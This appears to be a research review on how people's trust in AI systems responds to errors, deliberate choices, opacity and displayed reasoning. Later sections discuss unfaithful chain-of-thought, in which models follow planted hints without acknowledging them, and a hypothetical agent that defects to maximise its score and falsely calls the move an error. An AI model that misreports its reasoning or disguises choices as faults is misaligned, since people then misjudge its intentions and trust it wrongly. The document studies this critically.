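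*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with three sessions spread over a week. In each session, 201 people looked for houses that met certain requirements, with optional help from a recommendation system. The system was either accurate or inaccurate throughout each session, and the researchers tested all eight possible sequences.

Among people who got only one accurate session, those who got it first reported higher trust on average than those who got it last. Among people who got two accurate sessions, the order made no significant difference. When only the first session was inaccurate, trust rose in both later sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may forgive a system that seems to be learning.

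These are averages over three sessions, so the same objection applies. If each session counts as one success or failure, the Beta model with the earlier numbers gives people with only one accurate session an average of 0.49 if it came first and 0.29 if it came last. People with only one inaccurate session average 0.68 if it came last and 0.42 if it came first. The difference that Tolmeijer and colleagues found therefore needs no special explanation, but it is surprising that they found none in the other case. A bad first session seems to have done less harm than simple addition would imply, though with about 25 people in each group they could have missed a moderate effect.

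In their data, when the system was wrong in every session, the share of people who asked for its help fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last. People who had stopped asking would not have noticed if the system had improved.

### Recovery after an error by a language model

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an early error on the third. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model. Trust dropped immediately after the error and recovered much more slowly than the reliability ratings.

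Such a gap is to be expected, because people can rate a correct next answer as reliable without forgetting the previous mistake, while overall trust has to take that mistake into account. In the Beta example, two correct answers would raise trust from 0.67 to 0.80, and an error on the third question would lower it to 0.50. Trust would return to 0.80 only after twelve more correct answers, at question 15.

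The researchers also gave each participant one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and have some control. Trust recovered along the same curve with all three, quickly at first and then more slowly. Since no one went without an aid, the aids may all have helped equally or not at all.

Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may irrevocably damage trust. Their experiment can't establish that, because the error always came on the third question and they tracked recovery for only 17 more questions. A group that saw the error on question 15 might have lost just as much trust.

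### Errors at the end

Some experiments have found that late errors reduce trust more than early ones. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. Participants imagined that they were either looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful content on social media. Some participants saw no mistakes. The others saw the AI make one mistake, either severe or minor, by flagging something harmless in the first image, the last or one in between. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

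Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severe mistakes led to lower trust than minor ones (3.03 versus 3.27). People who saw a severe mistake at the end gave the lowest rating, 2.72, while those who saw a minor one at the end gave 3.35.

These effects are modest. Freel and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.04 each for severity, timing and their interaction. This statistic is the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other effects. By convention, 0.01 is small and 0.06 is medium. However, their test statistics imply values of about 0.01 for severity, 0.06 for timing and 0.04 for the interaction. Much of the timing effect also comes from the people who saw no mistake. Without them, timing was barely significant (p = 0.047) and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.08).

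The military groups showed the largest differences. A severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. But Freel and colleagues list no statistically significant difference between an early severe mistake and a late one, the comparison that would isolate timing. They also conclude that people were more forgiving in the social media setting, where a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.55 points. That drop was not significant, but with only about 23 people per group, it could easily be real.

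An experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance also found higher trust when an AI adviser's error came early. The timing made no significant difference to how closely people followed its advice. This is the reverse of what Kahr and colleagues found for reliance, and another reason not to infer behaviour from trust ratings.

Freel and colleagues attribute their result to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. Their participants rated the AI just after the last image, so those who saw a late mistake had no chance to see it do better. The Beta model would predict equal trust at that point, so lower trust after a late mistake is some evidence for recency. This result doesn't show that the late mistake would still matter after another thirteen correct classifications.

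An early violation therefore often causes the larger immediate fall in trust, but it's much less certain that it causes the larger permanent one. Lount and colleagues provide good evidence of lasting harm when people believed their partner was human, and Kim and colleagues provide some for algorithms. In the other experiments, people's trust mostly recovered when they kept seeing the machine do well and could recognise that it was doing so.

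If a system's reliability never changes, the order of its errors is no reason to trust it more or less. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the effect of order on trust by arranging outputs so that a session ends on a success. But many AI systems change, often through updates that users never hear about. A recent error is then better evidence of how the system works now than an old one, and people who give it more weight may be judging sensibly.

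## Whether the machine erred or chose

An AI agent that defects in round one may have misread the payoffs, or it may have defected to score more points. The person loses the same amount either way, but the cause affects what they should expect next. An agent that defected for points has the same reason to do it again, while one that misread the payoffs may not repeat the mistake.

Suppose one agent in ten always defects, and the others try to cooperate but defect by mistake in one round out of eight. If an agent defects in the first round, the probability that it always defects rises from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125), or about 47%. A person who then learned that the defection was a mistake could rule that out. Players in the experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues seem to have reasoned along these lines, since they retaliated less often after a first defection when they knew that errors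 were possible.

Whether the agent erred or chose can also matter to someone who will never meet it again. Economists use the term intention-based reciprocity for the tendency to punish a harm or reward a kindness more when the other party intended it. If people cared only about how much each party ended up with, intent would make no difference in a one-off meeting.

### Unfair offers from people and machines

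Researchers often study this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if not, both get nothing. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8, and gains nothing later if the game is played only once.

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount found that responders would accept a smaller share when a random device had set the split than when a proposer who stood to gain had set it. In *Testing Theories of Fairness* (2008), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used a game in which one player could give to or take from another, who could then pay to reward or punish the first. People rewarded and punished much less when a random device had determined the first player's move. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Sanfey and colleagues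 found that people rejected unfair offers from a computer less often than the same offers from a person.

The computer result is harder to interpret, because a computer lacks not only intentions but also any use for the money.

Experiments with newer AI systems have not consistently reproduced this result. The table compares an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues with *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) and *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, 2026).

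| Experiment | Measure | Human proposer | AI proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | Lowest offer people would accept, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Fu and colleagues | Acceptance of opening offers below half | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | Acceptance of 10 cents out of a dollar | 37.5% | 49.2% |

In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human, a statistically significant difference but only half a percent of the sum. In some groups the person who received ChatGPT's share had chosen to let it decide, and in others a random draw had made that choice, but this made no significant difference to how prosocially people behaved. People apparently didn't see delegating to an AI as unkind in itself.

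Fu and colleagues had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. A responder who rejected the opening offer could make a counteroffer, but the delay cut the value of their points to 40%. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points, and responders could not gain by rejecting that offer because even all 100 points in the next stage would have been worth only 40. They still rejected 18 of its 129 offers of less than half the points, although the researchers had told them that the AI's points would not count towards anyone's pay. They were either punishing the AI or had not worked out that rejection could not benefit them.

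In another group, a participant's pay could depend on what an AI had earned from someone else, and acceptance of unfair offers rose to 97.6%. Fu and colleagues think people became reluctant to hurt whoever might receive the AI's earnings. But the researchers told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have accepted to protect themselves. Each group had only 26 people, who each made several decisions, and the researchers' simplest test treats those decisions as independent.

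Only Vijayakumar and colleagues found the older pattern, and their offer was by far the most unfair. Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* gives the split as 90 cents for the proposer and 10 for the participant. PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally* gives the acceptance rates and reports that participants' belief that AI relies on reason statistically accounted for the difference between them. That is consistent with people taking a machine's low offer less personally, but this kind of statistical link can't prove that the belief changed their decisions.

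Other evidence suggests that people are no more lenient towards AI. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, paid participants for guessing how most others would judge various decisions. The 1,505 American participants rated rejecting an unfair offer as equally appropriate whether it came from a human or from a language model acting for a human. In a separate experiment on splits that the recipient could not refuse, 1,153 British participants rated a language model's stingy splits as less appropriate than a human's. People may therefore disapprove more of a machine's selfish choice without thinking it deserves more punishment. Niszczota and Antoniou also cite a 2025 study by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than those from a human.

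The 2003 result is therefore a poor guide to how people treat language models. These experiments also can't separate errors from choices, because even a very unfair offer looks deliberate.

### A failed sensor or a faster route

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, kept the harm the same and varied the explanation for it. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, each went on two simulated military missions to look for enemy troops. A partner with a sensor for explosives led the way. The partner was a virtual human soldier for half the participants and a four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot, while participants in the human group met the person controlling the soldier.

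On each mission the partner first guided the participant safely past an explosive. After its second instruction, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the participant but doing no damage. On one mission the partner then admitted giving bad advice and explained, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other it explained that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged having put the participant in danger.

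Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. The table shows the averages for both kinds of partner combined.

| Explanation | Ground of trust | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
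| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that the error explanation repaired trust on all three grounds (ability, integrity and benevolence), but that the choice explanation repaired it only on ability. After the choice explanation, trust based on integrity hardly changed and trust based on benevolence fell further. The interaction between explanation, ground of trust and time was highly significant, with an eta squared of 0.173, which is large by convention.

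Ability ratings regained less than half of what they had lost, even after the error explanation, so "repaired" is a little generous. The researchers had expected the partner to seem more competent after a deliberate choice than after a sensor failure, but it didn't. No group went without an explanation, so we don't know how far ratings would have recovered anyway as the mission continued without another explosion. Ability rose by about half a point after either explanation, and perhaps would have risen without one. The better evidence is the difference between the two explanations, which left benevolence ratings 1.1 points apart and integrity ratings 0.6 points apart.

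The distinction between error and choice may not fully explain that difference. The error explanation included an admission of failure, which made it close to an apology. It also blamed the sensor, which some participants treated as separate from the partner using it. Participants given the choice explanation learned halfway through the mission that speed had come before their safety. Kox and colleagues suggest that learning this so late may have seemed like a lack of honesty, which would help explain why integrity didn't recover.

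Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no detectable difference (eta squared 0.001). Benevolence ratings ended at 2.7 for both partners after the choice explanation and at 3.8 for both after the error explanation. The researchers had expected a difference, partly because Hidalgo and colleagues had concluded from earlier experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. But with 22 people per partner, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. Both partners were also virtual characters that participants could hear but not answer, which may have made them seem more alike than a real soldier and a real robot would.

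Participants had to follow their partner whatever they thought of it, so these results concern opinions. They liked the partner much less after the choice explanation than after the error explanation (eta squared 0.347). However, their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly, averaging 2.5 after the choice explanation and 3.0 after the error explanation.

### Three ways to lose a lender's money

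Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, did measure behaviour. Their 44 participants played a version of the trust game in which they could lend a "runner" up to $13 of real money a round. The runner collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn a return on the loan, then decided how much to send back. Participants believed the runner was either a person or a small humanoid robot, but the researchers had recorded all its moves in advance.

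The runner performed well in the first two rounds and let the lender down in the third and fourth. It did so in one of three ways, depending on the group:

- **Ability:** it ran into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes.
- **Benevolence:** it mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings it could not share with the lender.
- **Integrity:** it collected as many boxes as before but sent back less than it had promised.

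The lender lost the same amount each time. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), which covers the wider series of experiments, reports that the runner returned half of the loan.

The type of violation mainly affected ratings of the runner's ability, which fell furthest when the runner played badly (partial eta squared = 0.17 for the interaction between violation type and round). Benevolence and integrity ratings fell about equally whatever the runner had done wrong (0.02 and 0.03 for the same interaction), and the amount people lent did not differ significantly between violations.

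Whether the runner was a robot or a human made no significant difference to the ratings, but it did affect lending over time (partial eta squared 0.12). After the violations, people risked more money with the robot than with the human. Bad play appeared to damage the robot's perceived integrity more than the human's, and broken promises appeared to do the reverse, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

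Alarcon and colleagues warn that their sample was too small, and the extra lending to the robot did not recur in later work. *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated humans and robots differently on all three grounds of trust but treated them no differently in the game. Across the series, which included 953 people online and 204 in person, Alarcon reports that robots lost more perceived trustworthiness than humans after some violations. Ability violations did much more damage than the other two kinds.

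### Why the experiments disagree

The maze experiments seem to contradict the military one. Collecting red boxes and breaking a promise are choices, yet they did not lower perceived benevolence or integrity more than bad play did, most likely because the runner never explained itself. Lenders could see which boxes it collected but not how much money it had made. After a bad round, they couldn't rule out that it had also kept some of their money. When it chased red boxes, they couldn't tell whether it had chosen to or was playing badly.

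The two experiments look more alike if we use the military experiment's ratings from just after the explosion. At that point, Kox and colleagues' participants knew no more about the cause than the lenders did. Their ratings of the partner's ability had fallen by far the most, and ratings of its benevolence and integrity had fallen by similar, smaller amounts. The ratings diverged only when the partner gave its reason.

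The amount people lent may also be a poor measure of how they judged the cause. A lender who wants to make money cares about how much will come back, and the runner's past returns were the same in all three groups. Someone could think less of a cheat than of a clumsy runner and still lend both the same amount. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, people can show disapproval by giving up money.

Sample size probably contributed too. Alarcon and colleagues had only about 15 people for each violation, so they could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation. Kox and colleagues had the same number of participants, but each heard both explanations, which makes a difference between the explanations much easier to detect.

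The motives also differed, since the military partner took a risk to finish a shared task and the runner kept money for itself. Selfishness should have damaged perceived benevolence more, so this difference can't explain the results unless people found the selfish robot hard to believe. Alarcon and colleagues admit that the robot's selfishness may have confused participants, since robots have no use for money.

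When it is unclear whether a machine erred or chose, its manner may influence which one people infer. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes an experiment in which conversational mistakes made people more suspicious of an expressive robot than of an emotionless one. It attributes this to people taking the expressive robot's mistakes for social violations rather than malfunctions. That explanation relies partly on activity in a brain region associated with inferring intentions, which is only indirect evidence of what people thought. But it fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that participants condemned the language model's betrayals more than those of the supposed rule-based program.

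### An agent that defects because of its objective

Suppose Jiang and colleagues' model had defected because its instructions were to maximise its own score, and had then falsely described the move as an error. Judging by the military experiment, participants would probably have thought it more benevolent than if it had told the truth. But any trust this restored would have been unwarranted, because the model would still have had the same reason to defect.

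Designers who want people to keep using an agent therefore have an incentive to make it describe its choices as technical faults. The lower benevolence ratings after the agent said it had made a choice may have been a sensible response to accurate information, since a partner that puts speed before safety will probably do so again when time is short. If the agent had blamed its sensor, participants would have worried about the wrong thing, and a better sensor would not have made them safer.

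Some defections are real errors, like those GPT-4o made when it assumed standard payoffs in a game where they were flipped. Other cases are mixed, as when a developer wants an agent to cooperate but mistakenly rewards it only for its own points. The developer made an error, but the agent's defection follows from its objective and will recur until someone changes that objective. The most useful explanation would include all of this. Kox and colleagues note that a robot's choices reflect its developers' intentions, but they did not test whether people judge a robot less harshly when it tells them so.

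They do suggest that a partner could state its priorities before the task begins, which might make a later choice less damaging. In a prisoner's dilemma, if an agent announced that it would defect in round one, the person would have good reason to defect too and get 1 point instead of none. The agent would lose the person's cooperation in that round but would not have violated their trust.

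## How opacity and displayed reasoning change trust

If an agent states its priorities before a game, people don't have to guess why it defected. Without such a statement, they may not know that their partner is an AI, or what it is trying to achieve, such as whether its developer told it to maximise its own score. Even if they know both, they may not know how it got from its instructions to a particular move. Opacity usually means this last problem, that a user can't see or understand how an AI reached its decision.

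The effect on trust depends on what people don't know about the agent. People tend to cooperate less once they know that a partner is a machine, so hiding that fact can raise cooperation. If they don't know the agent's objective, they can't judge whether it means well. In a 50-round game, an agent built to maximise its own score might cooperate just like one built to maximise the joint score, then defect in the last round. If people don't know how the agent decides, they have more trouble interpreting its moves afterwards.

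*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) uses examples such as spam filters and credit scoring to trace opacity about decisions to three sources. A company or government may keep its system secret, users may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or a machine-learning system may be too complex for anyone to follow at the scale needed to make it useful. Each source needs a different remedy. Publishing a system ends the secrecy but helps only people who can read it. Someone with technical training can predict the next move of the simple Q-learning algorithm described earlier by reading its table. The same person could inspect the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from 2025 that anyone can download, and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

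### From one unexplained defection to distrust

Suppose the AI in the fifty-round game defects in round one and gives no reason. This opacity could turn one defection into lasting distrust. The person can't predict the next move, whereas someone who knew that the AI copied its partner would expect it to cooperate in round two. The person also can't tell whether a fault is temporary, since a misread payoff might affect one round or all fifty. They don't know whether the AI defected by mistake or on purpose, so they can't tell whether to doubt its ability or its benevolence. They may therefore plan for the worst and treat the AI as a partner that will always defect.

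How much that last step hurts the person depends on how long they keep assuming the worst. If the AI does copy its partner, a person who defects once in round two and then cooperates for the rest of the game ends with 146 points, only one fewer than if they had ignored the defection. If they never cooperate again, they end with 53. They would soon have evidence about which kind of AI they faced, because an AI that copies would cooperate in round two and one that always defects would not. Opacity therefore needn't do lasting harm to someone who keeps watching what the AI does and is willing to change their mind.

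A lack of information also doesn't force people to assume the worst. Lee and See argue that trust helps people cope with automation that is too complex to understand fully. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies a similar idea, from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, to language models. People often rely on these models' answers without checking them systematically, and trust takes the place of those checks, especially when time is short. On this view, opacity makes trust more necessary, and people may go on trusting until something goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues' participants, for instance, cooperated about as much with partners labelled as a language model as with those labelled as a rule-based program, although a language model is much harder to understand.

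People may also care more about what a machine will do than how it works. A single chat before the game greatly increased cooperation with GPT-5.2, even though a model's description of its intended strategy reveals nothing about its internal workings. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat was enough because the model was predictable and followed the rule it had stated. They didn't test this by making the model less predictable for some participants, but the explanation is plausible.

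### Explaining errors, and explaining too much

The best early evidence that opacity harms trust is *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. An automated aid helped the students decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

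When people don't know why an aid makes mistakes, they may not be able to tell a passing fault from a lasting one. If they know that an aid for spotting soldiers in slides sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers, they can discount its errors on shady slides and keep using it on the others. But this explanation doesn't show how often the aid is wrong, so it could be equally true of a good aid and a bad one. Dzindolet and colleagues found that giving people such an explanation increased their trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted.

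Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested different amounts of explanation in an online course where students graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. The 103 learners in the study had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could measure what grade they expected. One group saw only their final grade. A second also read how the algorithm had adjusted it, and a third saw this explanation along with the individual peer grades and the adjustments. Kizilcec then averaged each learner's answers to four questions into a trust score from 0 to 6.

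| Information shown | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade close to expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Learners who were disappointed with their grade trusted the system much less than other learners did if they saw only the grade, or if they saw the grade, an explanation of the grading procedure and further detail. There was no gap when learners saw the explanation without the further detail. Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restores trust and that further detail reduces it again.

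The explanation raised trust by 0.70 points among disappointed learners, but trust was 0.48 points lower with the explanation among those who got roughly the grade they expected. Together, these differences closed the gap between the two groups. Learning that some graders were biased may have worried people who had no complaint, though a difference this small could also be chance, since each average comes from only about 17 people. One of the four questions asked how well learners understood the grading, and an explanation could raise that score without making anyone trust the grading more.

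It is also unclear whether the extra detail did harm. Kizilcec suggests that the individual grades either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. But the grades may also have shown some learners that their graders disagreed widely, which would have made lower trust reasonable.

Across all 103 learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust. It seemed to matter mainly to those who were disappointed and wanted to know why. So the common claim that opacity erodes trust should be limited to cases where something has gone wrong and the person has noticed.

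### Displayed reasoning and private knowledge

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought, and many products show users some version of it. Showing this text appears to remove much of the models' opacity and should help people judge when to follow a model and when to overrule it.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affects trust, using 752 people who acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, and a formula known only to the researchers determined which decisions were correct.

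For the first twenty candidates, participants and the AI both knew the candidate's ratings for education and experience. For the next twenty, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Some participants saw no reasoning, some saw one line of argument leading to the recommendation, and some saw three.

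| Measure | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra human information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning, and the length of the reasoning made no significant difference. The effect was small when participants and the AI had the same information, and about twice as large when participants knew something important that the AI didn't. It should have been smaller in that case, because participants had more reason to overrule the AI.

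Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning leads people to trust AI too much and use their own knowledge less. The agreement figures support this fairly well. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence because each gain is the change in accuracy from the first half of the experiment to the second. The AI was more accurate than people in the first half, so participants who saw its reasoning did slightly better by following it more often. That higher starting point alone would make their gain smaller, even if they did no worse than the others in the second half.

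Participants received no feedback on their decisions, so none of them saw the AI fail. They could judge only the recommendation and the reasoning, and the reasoning could be sound for the two ratings the AI had. Nothing in the text would have shown them the effect of the missing rating.

### Explanations for answers that were half wrong

Reading the reasoning might be more useful when the mistake is in the reasoning itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with 125 high-school graduates. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and each correct judgement earned them 25 cents.

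The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
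|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers call the last column false trust. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for the traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted was 21 percentage points, about the same as with arguments for and against, compared with 6 points for people who saw only the answer. The answer-only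 group also had the highest rate of false trust.

The one-sided argument fits the researchers' conclusion better, because people who saw it accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Even so, they were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the seven-point drop among people who saw arguments for and against could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people who saw the trace accepted more right answers is only slightly stronger.

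Participants seem to have judged the answers partly by whether they found the traces helpful. When they rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated a trace as unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Being unable to follow the reasoning made people suspicious, and suspicion helped them on these problems, where half the answers were wrong.

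Their sense of understanding was unreliable in another way. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time and the full trace only 56.5%. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the argument after DeepSeek-R1 answered, so the argument could make the answer seem reasonable but did not record how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

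Even a model's own reasoning trace may leave out what determined its answer. A language model generates the trace the same way it generates the answer, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers often train such models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't directly reward an accurate account of how the model reached them. Something in the user's message can therefore change the answer without appearing in the trace.

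OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users of their products a summary of the reasoning trace rather than the trace itself, as Palod and colleagues point out. The hiring managers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues also read a rewritten version.

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They can test this by adding an influence to the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged relying on the hint.

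Reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of hints about an expert's opinion, and 35.5% of hints that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

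The measured rate depends heavily on the method. Young got 82.6% on the same cases by combining a keyword search with a panel of three other models. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this experiment but only 39% in an earlier one, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), where the hints were less explicit. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. Still, every model failed to mention an apparent influence at least a tenth of the time.

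People who read only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also counts keywords, found the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and the reverse in only 0.5%. These counts show only that a text mentioned the hint, and can't establish that the reasoning gave it as the cause of the answer.

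A model's displayed reasoning also may not show why it cooperates. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested how language models treated another AI when they were told different things about it. One fact about the other AI clearly affected whether a model gave that AI the tasks it preferred, but the model's chain of thought did not clearly name that fact as the reason. When developers provided only summaries of the reasoning, the summaries showed even less. The paper recommends studying what models choose as well as what they write.

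An unfaithful explanation may be worse than none for someone facing a defection. In the earlier example, a first-round defection raised the probability that an agent always defects to 47%, and learning that the move was a mistake reduced it to zero. Suppose the person instead reads displayed reasoning in which the agent calls the move a mistake. If every agent that made a mistake displays such reasoning, but so do three in ten of those that always defect, the probability falls only to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.1125), or about 21%. A person who believed the reasoning would put it at zero and trust the agent too much.

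### When opacity matters and which explanations help

Opacity is most likely to lower trust when someone notices a failure and has no explanation for it, as in the experiments with the camouflaged soldiers and the essay grades. When nobody notices a failure, opacity can lead people to trust too much, because they have no particular reason to look for a fault. Showing them the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably correct this. The hiring managers trusted the AI slightly more after reading reasoning that could not have taken the missing rating into account.

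An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs visibly between the two. A polished argument for an answer may read just as well when the answer is wrong. Arguments against the answer show readers where a mistake might be. A full reasoning trace may also do this, if the mistake is in the steps and the reader knows enough to follow them.

The layout of the steps also affects how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in reasoning written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and asked 50 people to find them. People located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step text but only 57.1% in text that first set out a plan and then carried it out. The planned format was still the most popular, with 26% of votes compared with 22% for plain steps. People also saw errors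 that weren't there more often in the planned format (19.2% compared with 7.7%), but this is a difference of only about three people. Everyone saw six versions of the same problem and may have found some errors by comparing them, so a user with only one version would probably find errors harder to spot.

Making a model's reasoning easier to read doesn't make it more faithful. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 participants understood a model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort from interactive diagrams than from the raw text. The paper doesn't claim that the text reflects what happens inside the model.

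Links to outside evidence avoid this problem because a reader can check a claim against its source, however the model arrived at it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about scholarly papers to its supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Several participants edited little in the time available, so they may have become more sceptical without being able to act on it.

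Telling people what the AI doesn't know may help more than showing how it reasoned. When the hiring managers received the extra rating and learned that the AI lacked it, their agreement with the AI fell by 9 to 11 percentage points, a much larger change than the displayed reasoning produced. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the rating, but it shows that the managers could rely less on the AI when they had a specific reason to.

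In a repeated game, the most useful explanation may be a rule that the person can check against the agent's moves. If an agent announces that it will cooperate until its partner defects, one unprovoked defection shows that it didn't follow the rule, even to a person who knows nothing about how the agent works. The person still wouldn't know whether the agent had made a mistake or had never intended to follow the rule, but they would know not to rely on the announcement alone.

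## Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

An agent that has broken the rule it announced can try to regain the person's trust with words. Researchers call anything said or done for that purpose trust repair. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) divides verbal trust repair into apologies, denials, explanations and promises. The table shows what each might sound like if a delivery robot brought the wrong parcel.

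| Repair | Sample sentence | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I brought you the wrong parcel." | The person sees regret and forgives |
| Denial | "I brought the parcel with your name on it, so someone else must have mixed them up." | The person blames someone else |
| Explanation | "The label was torn, and I misread the last digit." | The person understands what happened |
| Promise | "From now on I'll scan every label twice." | The person looks ahead instead of back |

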